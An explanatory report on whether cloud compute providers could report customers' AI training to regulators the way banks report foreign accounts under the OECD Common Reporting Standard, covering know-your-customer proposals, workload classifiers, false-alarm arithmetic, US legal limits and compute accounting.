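# Cloud providers as reporters of computing use: where the comparison with banks fails

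## What do banks report about foreign customers, and why can they?

Under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), an international standard for tax reporting, banks and other financial institutions tell their local tax authority about accounts held by foreign residents. That authority passes the data to the account holder's country of tax residence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy states, adopted the standard in February 2014 and amended it in August 2022, according to the OECD's *Consolidated text of the Common Reporting Standard* (2025). By November 2025, tax authorities in 116 jurisdictions had begun to exchange data. In 2024, they exchanged information on more than 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion, according to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025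 Update* (2025).

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence have a problem that looks similar. A company can build an AI system on rented computers in another country, and the government whose rules bind that company may never learn of it. Since 2023, researchers in AI policy have proposed that the businesses that rent out the computers take on duties modelled on those of banks. The idea is attractive because bank reporting already works across borders and at enormous scale. Whether it would work for computing depends on why it works for money, which a single bank account can illustrate.

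### One account, from opening to exchange

Suppose a woman who lives in France opens a savings account at a bank in Mauritius. She gives the bank a self-certification, a signed statement of where she is resident for tax. The OECD's *International Standards for Automatic Exchange of Information in Tax Matters* requires a valid one to include her name, her home address, every country where she is tax resident, her tax number for each country that will receive a report, and her date of birth. The bank should normally have it on the day the account opens, but it has up to 90 days in special cases, such as when a court order changes who holds the account.

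The bank then makes a modest check of the statement against its own files. Under the OECD's *Standard for Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information in Tax Matters* (2017), it must "confirm the reasonableness" of the certification using the information it gathered when it opened the account, including the identity papers that other laws require it to collect. If those papers show an address in Germany, the bank needs either a new certification or an explanation supported by documents. In the OECD's example, a customer's certified residence conflicts with her address, but she passes the check by explaining that she is a diplomat and showing her diplomatic passport. Under *Reportable Information*, guidance from the UK tax authority HMRC, a customer who has just moved to Spain may explain that Spain has not yet issued a tax number, but the bank may accept that explanation for only 12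 months.

For accounts older than the rules, a bank can search its records for signs of foreign residence: a mailing address or telephone number abroad, a standing instruction to pay money into a foreign account, or a power of attorney for someone with a foreign address. Banks must do more for some company accounts, which matters here because the heavy users of AI computing are companies. If a company mostly holds investments and does no real trade of its own, the bank must find out which people control it and also report any who live abroad.

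Once a year, the bank sends a report on the woman in France. It gives her name, address, tax residence, tax number and date of birth, the account number, the bank's own name and identifying number, the balance on the last day of the year, and the interest the bank paid her during the year. If she also kept shares or bonds there, the bank would report the dividends, any other income and the gross proceeds of sales. The report states the currency of each amount. For years from 2026 onwards, the *Income Tax (Common Reporting Standard) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* in the Government Gazette of Mauritius (2026) also require the bank to report whether she gave a valid self-certification, what type of account she has, and whether she shares it with anyone.

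The report goes to the Mauritian tax authority, which forwards it to the French one. No French official asked for it, and nobody suspected the customer of anything. The French authority can compare the report with her tax return.

### Why the figures hold up

A bank deposit is a debt the bank owes its customer, so the bank has to record the balance correctly to do business at all. Overstating the balance would cost the bank money, and a customer whose balance was too low would use her own statements to claim the rest. Two parties with opposite interests therefore check the balance all year before any tax authority sees it, so the CRS only adds a duty to report a number the bank already has.

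Strictly, this argument applies only to deposits. The CRS also covers securities in custody, which the bank holds for the customer but does not owe her, along with some insurance contracts and stakes in investment funds. A weaker version of the argument applies to custody, because a bank that lost count of its customers' shares could not carry out a sale or pass on a dividend.

The identity half of the report has no such protection. A bank earns nothing from knowing where its customer pays tax, and a customer who evades tax has a reason to lie about it. Five sections of the OECD standard (III to VII) therefore cover how to identify the customer, while the amounts take up a few lines of Section I. The additions for 2026 also give the tax authority more information about the customer's status and documents, but do not change how the balance and interest are reported.

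Amounts of money can also be added together, so the French authority can convert her balances in Mauritius and Singapore into euros and work out how much she holds in the two places. Spreading her savings over ten banks would not keep them from being reported, because banks must report new individual accounts whatever their balance, and all ten would send a report. However, the reported balance is for a single day, and if she closes an account during the year, the bank reports the closure but not the sum that was in it, as the OECD's commentary makes clear. The figures for interest and sale proceeds cover the whole year, which partly fills this gap.

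The amount the bank reports is very nearly the amount that the tax law is about, which is probably the most important of these features for the comparison with computing. Interest is income, and France taxes income. If her declared earnings cannot explain a large balance, the tax authority has a reason to ask where the money came from. It makes no difference whether she was saving for a house or a boat, so neither the bank nor the tax authority needs to know.

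The OECD credits its Common Reporting Standard with over €135 billion that governments have raised through voluntary disclosure programmes and other offshore tax initiatives since committing to it, and with a 20% fall in financial investments in international financial centres. The first figure includes everything those programmes and initiatives raised, so it overstates the effect of the standard alone. Implementation is also uneven, even though banks hold good data. The OECD's Global Forum, which monitors tax transparency, has reviewed implementation in 108 jurisdictions and rated 63% of them "On Track".

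This kind of reporting already extends beyond banks. The OECD's *Tax Transparency Resource Centre* lists related frameworks for crypto-assets and for online platforms through which sellers earn income. Both still cover things with a price and serve tax purposes, so extending the reporting to computing would be a bigger step.

### The other duty: reporting suspicion

Banks also have to look for crime. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, was the first paper to work out a bank-style scheme for computing in detail. It summarises the American rules on money laundering and terrorist finance. Under these rules, a US bank must identify its customers, assess the risk each one presents, look harder at the riskier ones, establish who ultimately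 owns or controls a corporate customer, monitor accounts over time, and report suspicious activity to the government. The duty to establish who the customer is, and who owns or controls it, is called know-your-customer, or KYC.

The two duties share some paperwork, since a bank may check a tax self-certification against its KYC file, but otherwise they differ. Under the CRS, a bank reports the account of every foreign resident whom the rules cover, without judging whether the customer is honest. To report suspicion, it has to decide what behaviour is suspicious and pick out the few customers who show it. CRS reports routinely go abroad, while a suspicion report goes to a national agency, in the United States the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which may then share intelligence with its counterparts elsewhere.

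American law on money laundering does have one mechanical rule, which requires banks to report transactions above $10,000 in a day. Customers responded by splitting payments to stay below this threshold, a practice known as structuring. The CRS largely avoids this problem because it has no threshold for most new accounts.

Judging behaviour is also expensive, and banks did not start doing it voluntarily. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. They also write that US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

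### Computing for hire

Describing what an equivalent report might contain requires a few computing terms. An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers. To train it, a computer feeds in data, measures how far the output is from what it should be, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The whole computation is called a training run. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference. Both consist essentially of additions and multiplications. Each of these is one operation, and the total number of operations is the usual measure of a training run's size. "Compute" means the computing power used for training and inference.

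Developers do this work on AI accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations side by side. The Nvidia H100, a well-known example, has a peak speed of roughly a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) operations per second in a number format common in training. Real jobs run below the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and the share that a job achieves is its utilisation. As a rough illustration, 10,000 such chips that run for 30 days at 40% utilisation perform about 10²⁵ operations:

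10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 2.6 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

Accelerators sit inside servers, cables link the servers into clusters, and a data centre supplies the cluster with power and cooling. Building a data centre is expensive, so many AI developers rent. A cloud customer connects over the internet, loads its own software, and pays for chips by the hour. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the best-known sellers. The policy literature calls such a company a "compute provider". "Operator" is a shorter word for any company that makes computing hardware available to customers, whatever else it does.

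A customer's workload is the job it runs. Its allocation is the hardware the operator makes available to it, and the time for which that hardware is available. An hourly bill is based on the allocation, so a thousand chips reserved for a hundred hours cost the same whether the customer trains a model on them, answers queries, or leaves them idle.

### What Egan and Heim take from banking

Egan and Heim started from a gap in American export controls. By 2023 the United States restricted the sale of advanced accelerators to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud. They thought banning such rentals would be a mistake, since American operators would lose business and Chinese firms would turn to suppliers the US government cannot observe. Rental also had an advantage over sale, because an operator can cut off a customer at any moment, while nobody can recall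 an exported chip.

They propose that the US government set a threshold in total operations, at first around the size of the largest training runs of the day, such as the one for OpenAI's GPT-4. An operator would identify any customer on course to cross it. The operator would keep on file the customer's proof of incorporation, its directors, its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the company) with their dates of birth and home addresses, and a general description of the intended use. It would track the customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks. It would also report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile. Possible signs include close ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, and a request for far more computing than the leading models typically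 need.

Most of this is anti-money-laundering law applied to data centres. The operator assesses its customers and reports the worrying ones to its own government, here the US Department of Commerce. The customer's home state (the state with a legal claim over it) need not be involved. The international side also follows the anti-money-laundering model. Egan and Heim point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of jurisdictions that fail to meet them.

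The threshold comes closer to the CRS. Operators bill by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim argue that operators can convert those hours into operations without looking at a customer's code or data. They also expect customers to fall into two groups, many far below the threshold and a handful well above it. If so, operators would seldom have to decide a borderline case. But Egan and Heim also foresee structuring, in which developers split a project into smaller pieces or spread it over several operators. They propose that operators share information with each other to address this, which US antitrust law may restrict.

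On this point the CRS looks like the better precedent. Banks do not have to compare notes about a customer under it, because all the reports reach one tax authority, which can add them up. An AI regulator in the customer's home state could in principle do the same with reports from several operators, but only if the figures could be added and the total helped it judge whether the customer had followed the rules. The comparison with money is weaker here, because operation counts need interpretation that a euro of interest does not. Egan and Heim treat the number of operations as an indication of what a model can do, and they want the threshold reviewed regularly because better training methods get the same result from less computing.

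### Four roles for an operator

A wider job description for operators comes from Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They give the operator four roles.

As a securer, a cloud provider protects the data centre and the models inside it from theft and sabotage. As a record keeper, it keeps information about who used its hardware and how much, most of which it already collects for billing. As a verifier, it checks who the customer is, whether a workload is training or inference, how many operations the workload used and, perhaps one day, details such as what data went into the training. As an enforcer, it refuses or withdraws access when a customer breaks the rules. The paper rates record keeping as highly feasible with existing technology and most verification as likely feasible for large workloads, although there are limits to what a provider can see of a customer's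 work.

Heim and colleagues keep reporting separate from all four. In many cases, they write, an operator should store its records and hand them over only when existing law requires it, such as under a warrant. They would reserve unprompted reports for cases such as a very large training run. The CRS is nearly the reverse, since its purpose is routine transmission and the French authority receives the data without having to ask.

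Compared with these roles, a bank's job under the CRS is rather small. It keeps records, verifies identity and residence, and reports, but it does not police its customers. When an older account lacks a tax number, the bank must make reasonable efforts to obtain it, but the OECD notes that those efforts do not necessarily include closing or blocking the account. A computing version could be equally narrow, with the operator recording how much each customer rented, checking the customer's identity, and reporting once a year.

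Heim and colleagues want more from verification than that. In one of their scenarios, a developer tells the operator that it used its chips to train several small models, rather than a single large one that would have triggered a legal duty. The operator compares this claim with the usage it can observe and flags any mismatch. The equivalent for a bank would be confirming to the tax authorities what its customers had spent their money on, which banks do not do. The operator's check is needed because the total amount of computing does not show whether the developer broke a rule, whereas the total is enough for a tax authority.

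### Which parts have a counterpart

Heim and colleagues, like Egan and Heim, take their banking precedent from the rules against money laundering. The table below uses the CRS instead, a comparison that appears in neither paper. It pairs the items in the OECD's text with the information that these researchers expect operators to hold, and the last column marks the pairs that are open to doubt.

| Bank reporting under the CRS | Candidate in computing | Does the pair hold? |
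|---|---|---|
| The bank reports | The operator reports | **Doubtful.** Several companies may stand between the owner of the chips and their user, and some users own their chips |
| Account | Rental contract and the allocation under it | Yes |
| Self-certified tax residence, with a check against the bank's files | Self-certified home state, with a check against the operator's files | **Doubtful.** A corporate group can rent through a subsidiary in another country |
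| People who control a shell company | Beneficial owners of the customer | Yes. Egan and Heim would collect much the same particulars |
| Balance on the last day of the year | None. Unused chip time does not accumulate | **No counterpart** |
| Interest and sale proceeds during the year | Chip-hours or operations during the year | **Doubtful.** Operators bill hours, while the proposed threshold counts operations |
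| Money, which adds up across banks | Operations, which the operator estimates from chip type, hours and utilisation | **Doubtful.** Utilisation differs from job to job and does not appear on an hourly bill |
| The amount bears directly on tax owed | The size of a training run decides whether an AI rule applies | **Doubtful.** A yearly total mixes training with inference, and many small runs with one large one |
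| Tax authority in the bank's country | A computing authority in the data centre's country | **Doubtful.** A country that attracts data centres with lax rules has little reason to create one |
| Tax authority in the customer's country of residence | AI regulator in the customer's home state | **Doubtful.** More than one state may have a claim over the same customer |

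## What can a cloud operator see of a customer's work, and may it tell?

A bank reports a balance that is already in its books, but a cloud operator has only some of the facts about a customer's job on record. Suppose a French company rents 8,000 accelerators in a Malaysian data centre for 60 days to train a model. The operator knows what it needs to bill the company. It could measure some other things about the job, and it has promised its customers not to look at the rest.

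Heim and colleagues sort this information into five layers, based on conversations with operators and the privacy policies of large and small operators. The table gives their judgement of each layer.

| Layer | Examples | Do operators collect it already? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, network addresses, times of access | Yes | Yes, much of it |
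| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, to keep the equipment healthy | Only by changing the job, which probably slows it down |
| Chip measurements | How busy a chip's cores and memory are | Some operators do | Only by changing the job, which probably slows it down |
| Code and data | Programs, training data, settings | No | Unclear, since it depends on how the operator would check |

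### What each layer shows

Cloud operators have as much trouble as banks in verifying who their customers are. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company and its owners. This would be far too expensive to do for every cloud customer, but operators could limit it to the very few who rent thousands of accelerators at a time.

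The comparison with a bank works best for billing. The French company's invoice covers 8,000 chips for 1,440 hours, or about 11.5 million chip-hours. The operator and the customer have opposite interests in that figure, as a bank and a depositor do in a balance. The invoice narrows down what the company could have done with the chips, though it does not show what the company did. A customer who wants tens of thousands of accelerators joined by a very fast network probably intends to train a large model, and the chip-hours show whether a training run of a given size was possible.

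An operator can learn more about the work itself by measuring activity in the cluster. When thousands of chips train one model, they have to exchange results continually, so traffic between the servers is heavy and regular, while little data needs to enter or leave the data centre. Requests to a chatbot service, by contrast, arrive over the internet and rise and fall through the day.

Chip measurements also help an operator tell training from inference, because an accelerator's cores tend to be busy more steadily during training. The number format helps distinguish AI work from scientific computing, because AI work often uses less precise numbers. Heim and colleagues note that measuring a single customer in this much detail would be unusual, and that the operator's terms of service would have to provide for it.

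Only the code and data would show directly what the French company built. If a rule depends on whether a developer trained on genetic sequences or ran a particular safety test, the other four layers are not enough to determine that.

### Virtual machines, bare metal and encryption

How much of this an operator can see depends on what it rents out. Many customers rent a virtual machine, which looks like a separate computer but is created by a program called a hypervisor on the physical server. The operator controls the hypervisor, which runs beneath the customer's software, and can take chip measurements from there.

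A customer can also rent whole servers as "bare metal", with no hypervisor, and install all the software itself. The operator still runs the network, supplies the power and counts the hours, but chip measurements become difficult to collect, according to Heim and colleagues. Any reading that passes through the customer's software is also only as trustworthy as the customer. Large AI jobs usually run on servers dedicated to one customer, so the operator may know least about the jobs that most interest a regulator. It owns the building, however, so it can measure electricity outside the server.

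Encryption further limits what an operator can see. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all encrypt stored data, and that customers of Amazon and Microsoft can choose to hold the keys themselves. Ordinarily a processor has to decrypt data before it can calculate with it, and at that point someone who controls the machine could in principle read it. Confidential computing prevents this by doing the calculation inside a protected area of the hardware that the operator's staff and software cannot read. Nvidia's H100 has such an area, as do data-centre processors from AMD and Intel.

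An operator that cannot read any of the French company's data still bills the company, so it knows that the company had 8,000 chips for 60 days. It also knows roughly how much electricity the chips drew.

### Telling training from inference

Proposals that focus on training require more information than the bill provides, because the same 11.5 million chip-hours could have been used to train one large model or fifty small ones, or to run a popular chatbot. Workload classification attempts to infer the kind of job from hardware measurements.

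The main evidence available to Heim and colleagues in 2024 came from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI accelerators. Other researchers used it to train classifiers, which told AI jobs apart across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Separating training from inference is a different task, so this result only shows that hardware measurements contain a good deal of information about the work. Telling architectures apart could also be useful, for instance in applying the exception for recommender systems in the US rule of November 2026.

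Heim and colleagues also interviewed six commercial operators, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that operators often already collect cluster and chip measurements, and use them to understand customers' jobs and tune their own services. At least some companies therefore already have data that classification would draw on.

They were cautious about the accuracy figures, for good reasons. The figures came mostly from jobs that researchers ran themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers would use. The tests also covered only a few hardware set-ups and sizes. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Typical training runs also change as developers find better methods and buy new chips, so somebody would have to keep the classifier up to date.

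The suggested procedure combines the classifier with customers' own declarations. The operator lists the hardware configurations it offers that are big enough to train a leading model. It asks each customer who wants one to declare what the hardware is for, checks the declaration against the measurements, and follows up where the classifier is unsure. Banks handle self-certifications of tax residence in much the same way.

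### Newer tests

Three studies from 2026 give better numbers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) trained a classifier to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Detailed profiling tools are impractical in a working data centre, since one earlier method that relied on them added 1,200% to 5,300% to a job's running time. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, the classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the rest.

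Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took measurements from outside the machine. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data.

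A chip's power draw can help distinguish training from inference. Inference only runs data through the model (the forward pass). Training adds a backward pass, which finds how each of the model's numbers contributed to the error, and an update that changes those numbers. During the update the chip mostly waits for its memory, so its power draw dips briefly, and this dip is the most recognisable sign of training.

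Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but fitted the detector only to the declared work, in this case inference and idling, with no examples of training. The detector flags anything that doesn't match the declared work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

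This approach depends heavily on complete recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the detector's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. A customer who began an honest but new kind of job could set off similar false alarms. A subtler and worse mistake was to leave idling out of the recordings that the detector learned from but include it in those that set its alarm threshold. The threshold then rose so far that the detector stayed silent through every episode of training on the test day. Kimpson's remedy is to test the detector now and then with known training. The working version flagged all of it, and the faulty version flagged 0.17%.

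These results only partly answer the doubts of 2024. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier stayed above 99% accuracy on undisguised jobs run on a type of chip left out of its training, which largely deals with the worry about hardware variety. But in all three studies the researchers ran the jobs themselves, on at most eight chips, while the French company in the example has 8,000. A job of that size might well be easier to recognise, because it produces so much traffic between servers, but the researchers did not test this. Customers who deliberately disguise training can lower the detection rate, but the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also cut training speed by between 28% and 69%.

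### Why 95% accuracy gives mostly false alarms

Suppose operators run 10,000 large jobs in a year, 20 of which are training runs that the law requires someone to report. A classifier that is right 95% of the time, for both reportable jobs and others, would flag 19 of the 20 reportable jobs. It would also wrongly flag 499 of the other 9,980. An official who opens the file on a flagged job would therefore have less than a 4% chance of finding a reportable one.

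Rahman and Tajdari's error rates would improve this, but most flags would still be wrong. The classifier would catch nearly all 20 reportable jobs and wrongly flag about 305 others, so only roughly 6% of its flags would be right. In their own test, 97% of the flags were right, but more than 60% of the runs in that test were training, whereas only one job in 500 is reportable here. For half its flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of the jobs that aren't reportable.

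Rahman and Tajdari's rates apply to 30-second windows, and a 60-day job contains 172,800 of them. Combining these windows gives an operator much more evidence and largely cancels out random errors. It does not remove errors with a fixed cause, because a legitimate job that happens to resemble training will do so in every window.

The other is size. An operator can use the bill alone to exclude jobs too small to matter before running any classifier. If this leaves 200 jobs instead of 10,000, with the same 20 reportable ones among them, a 95% classifier flags 19 correctly and only nine wrongly. The billing layer, though the least informative about the work, may therefore reduce false alarms more than a better classifier would. Filtering by size helps less if many of the biggest customers are running chatbots, since their rentals are just as large.

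The number of chips also matters for a monitor that runs all the time. If each of 10,000 chips produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, together they would produce more than 1,100 an hour. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, and a sensible operator would pool the readings of chips that work on the same job. Even so, nobody could investigate alarms one chip at a time.

### Does reinforcement learning blur the picture?

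The signatures described so far come from training on a fixed body of data. Developers now also make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Writing the attempts uses the hardware in the same way as inference, so a training job can spend much of its time on what looks like ordinary use.

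None of the three studies from 2026 tested this. Rahman and Tajdari's ordinary training runs were conventional supervised training and fine-tuning, some of it spread over several chips. Gargiulo and Kulp tested three variants of fine-tuning, and Kimpson tested two. Heim and colleagues had already limited their claim in 2024, rating classification as likely feasible for large-scale inference and for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large dataset. They placed reinforcement learning in a later stage they called enhancement.

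Steady chip use and an absence of inference are probably poor signs of reinforcement learning. Updates to the model's parameters should still be a useful sign, because a model cannot learn unless its parameters change. The closest evidence comes from Kimpson's test day, when short episodes of training alternated with inference. The detector caught all 188 episodes that he scored, typically within three seconds. However, his model was tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters, and generation and updating took place on the same chip.

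In reinforcement learning, a large developer can use one group of servers to generate attempts and another to update the model. The first group would then appear to run only inference, and the operator would have to notice from the network traffic that it keeps receiving new versions of the model from the second. Reinforcement learning therefore probably makes training harder to distinguish from inference for an operator who looks at individual chips, and less so for one who looks at the whole cluster. Whether the generated attempts should count towards the size of the training run is a separate question about how much computing to report.

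### What contracts and statutes allow

Even an operator that could see everything a customer did would need permission to report it. Its contracts are probably the smallest obstacle. Under its terms, as Lu summarises them, Amazon does not access or use customers' content without their consent and discloses it only to comply with the law or a binding order. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and hands data over only in response to valid legal process, such as a subpoena. Google's terms are less explicit and let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. These promises mainly protect content, and Amazon's and Microsoft's allow disclosure where the law requires it. Operators treat customer records less strictly than content, and Heim and colleagues found that operators already share some of these records with other companies for fraud prevention and marketing.

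American statute law is a more serious problem. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that operators report foreign customers who train large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, objected that this is forbidden by the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers of communication and storage services may tell the government about their customers. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* (2024) lists email addresses, telephone numbers, card numbers and digital wallet identifiers among the details that an operator may not disclose without a subpoena or other legal process. The group asked the department to drop the duty to disclose, confine it to companies outside the act, or explain how it is compatible with the act.

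This objection applies even to the customer's identity, which seems the most harmless part of a report. A computing version of the CRS could leave out code, data and chip measurements, but it would still need the identity. But the objection concerns a rule made by a government department, which cannot override an act of Congress. Congress could create an exception for computing reports, and a country without such an act would not have the problem. CDT also warned that collecting so much about foreign customers, and keeping it for so long, might conflict with European data-protection law, and an American exception would not resolve that conflict.

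### What the US Constitution protects

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Lu, writing as a student at Stanford Law School, argues that it permits reports on how much computing a customer used. American courts hold that people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a third party. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), for example, the Supreme Court allowed the government to obtain the numbers a suspect had dialled because the telephone company recorded them for its own business. Lu expects that, by analogy, the amendment does not protect purchases of computing or logs of its use.

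She expects encrypted content to fall inside it. Some courts have compared encryption to a locked container, whose owner plainly wants to keep others out. But the legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which the amendment has never protected. The courts have not settled the matter for data in the cloud.

Workload classification lies between these two cases, and here the operator's reason for looking at a job matters. The amendment binds the government and anyone who acts as its agent. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it compared customers' files with known images of child abuse, because the law required it to report any such images it found but not to search for them. Lu concludes that a duty to report training runs that an operator already knows about would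 probably be upheld. A duty to look for them might make the operator a government agent and its monitoring a search. An operator that already analyses chip measurements to improve its service would have a better defence than one that builds a classifier because the law requires it.

The First Amendment limits what the government can force a company to say. Courts are lenient about compelled statements by businesses if the statements are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. Lu thinks a report of when a training run took place and how much computing it used would meet that standard, but a judgement about whether a model could serve malicious purposes might not, since operators would have to guess. She argues that an order to write software that breaks the operator's own encryption would be unconstitutional, though some scholars think purely functional code is not speech. The 2016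 dispute between Apple and the FBI over a locked iPhone raised the same issue but ended before a court could fully resolve it.

Lu does not address a difficulty in her example of a safe report. An operator can state as a fact that a customer had 8,000 chips for 60 days. To say that the customer used them for training, it must rely on the customer's word or a classifier's inference, and an inference that is wrong for one innocent job in 20 is hard to describe as purely factual. The bill is legally the safest thing to report and also the hardest to falsify, largely because the operator produces it in the normal course of business, whatever the government wants.

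American bank customers have less legal protection. In an older case, also called *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a customer had no Fourth Amendment interest in the cheques and deposit slips that his bank kept, because he had given the information to the bank and the documents were its business records. Congress restored some protection in the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, but exempted reports that other federal laws require.

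For billing records, an operator's customers may be in much the same position as a bank's, apart from the Stored Communications Act. Content is different, because a bank has to read a payment instruction to carry it out, while an operator can run a job for two months without reading any of it. Encrypted computing is more like a safe-deposit box, where the bank knows who rents the box and for how long, but not what is inside.

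### Could an operator do without seeing the work?

A supporter of the bank model can reply that these problems come from asking operators for too much. The CRS works even though banks do not know what their customers are saving for. An operator could likewise report the French company's name and its use of 8,000 chips for 60 days, with no classifier and no access to content. The French regulator would then ask the company what it had done with them. Because the operator would report only these facts, it would not wrongly accuse 499 innocent customers.

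This is probably the right starting point for a report, but the regulator still has to do the sorting, and the report doesn't make that any easier. If the French company answers that it trained fifty small models, the regulator can't check that answer against the report the way a tax official can check a tax return.

Hardware attestation might supply the missing check. A chip with this feature carries a secret key, which it can use to sign a statement about the software it is running. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature. Combined with confidential computing, this could let the company prove a chosen fact to the operator or the regulator without revealing its code or data. The fact could be the number of operations in a training run, the result of a safety test, or that the company did not use a certain dataset. Lu favours such techniques because they could give regulators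 an answer without making operators inspect their customers' work.

The customer's bill would still be needed, because a company could use attestation to prove that one job was harmless while not disclosing another. The operator knows from billing how many chip-hours the company used in total, so a regulator could ask for proofs that account for all of them and investigate any that were left over.

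In 2026 this is still some way from routine use. The protected hardware is on the market, and large operators rent it out, but there is no established way to get from "this chip runs this software" to a reliable statement about how a model was trained. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such methods had not been fully validated in practice, and that proofs about training were less developed than proofs about finished models. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) still describes current chips as offering "limited trusted telemetry", meaning few measurements that an outsider can rely on if the machine's owner might tamper with them.

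Rahman and Tajdari say a regulator could trust their classifier on such a machine only if the chip protected the readings from alteration, signed them so that nobody could substitute old readings from a permitted job, and proved that the monitoring software was genuine. They treat this as a hardware problem for others to solve, and Gargiulo and Kulp also call tamper-resistant readings a research priority. A foreign regulator that has to trust the operator needs all of these protections, but an operator watching its own tenant needs less, because it controls the building and can trust its own electricity meter.

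## What quantity of computing would be reported?

The operator of the Malaysian data centre knows which chips the French company rented and for how long, but AI laws set their thresholds by the number of operations that went into a single model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the main examples. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10²⁶ operations.

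An operator could report at least six quantities relevant to such a threshold. The table gives each one for the French company's use of 8,000 chips for 60 days, assuming the chips are Nvidia H100s, run at 40% utilisation and cost $2 an hour each. US export controls measure a chip's speed in total processing performance, or TPP.

| Quantity | For the French company | Who can measure it? | What does it miss? |
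|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware rented | 8,000 chips, or 127 million TPP | The operator, from the contract | How long the customer keeps the chips |
| Accelerator-hours | 11.5 million | The operator, from the bill | The speed of the chips |
| Operations possible | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | Anyone with the bill and the chip's specifications | Idle time, and the gap between peak and real speed |
| Operations measured | About 1.6 × 10²⁵ | The operator, if it can take readings from the chips | Which operations belonged to which job |
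| Operations in one training run | Anything from zero to 1.6 × 10²⁵ | The developer | Computing that the finished model uses |
| Money spent | About $23 million | Both parties, from their accounts | The type of hardware, and any discount |

Cloud operators know what hardware a customer uses and for how many hours, but every threshold for a model is based instead on the size of a training run, which only the developer can know.

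### Hardware, hours and money

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the H100 a TPP of 15,832, equivalent to a peak of 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so its TPP is the same. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips in a group.

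Aggregate TPP measures how much computing a customer could do in one second. A customer who rents 8,000 H100s for an afternoon therefore has the same aggregate TPP as one who keeps them for a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) separates this capacity from the work a customer gets done over a period. Capacity suits a cap on how much hardware a customer may have at once, while work done suits a threshold on training runs.

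Accelerator-hours measure how long chips are used, without accounting for their speed. Nvidia's newer B200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000, so an hour on it is equivalent to roughly 2.3 hours on an H100. A report in hours would therefore need a separate line for each type of chip, much as a bank has to state the currency of each balance.

Both parties already record spending in their accounts, and it can be added up across operators, but it is a poor measure of computing. Large customers negotiate discounts, an invoice may also cover storage and technical support, and a developer partly owned by its cloud operator may not pay the market price. New chips also tend to make each operation cheaper, so $23 million buys more computing over time. Spending is probably more useful as a cross-check, since a company whose accounts show $23 million of rentals could hardly claim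 to have used only a million chip-hours.

### From hours to operations

Heim and colleagues call the conversion of hours into operations "compute accounting". Avellar and Grunewald want cloud operators to do it for their largest customers, with this formula:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

For the French company this gives:

8,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 5.2 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵

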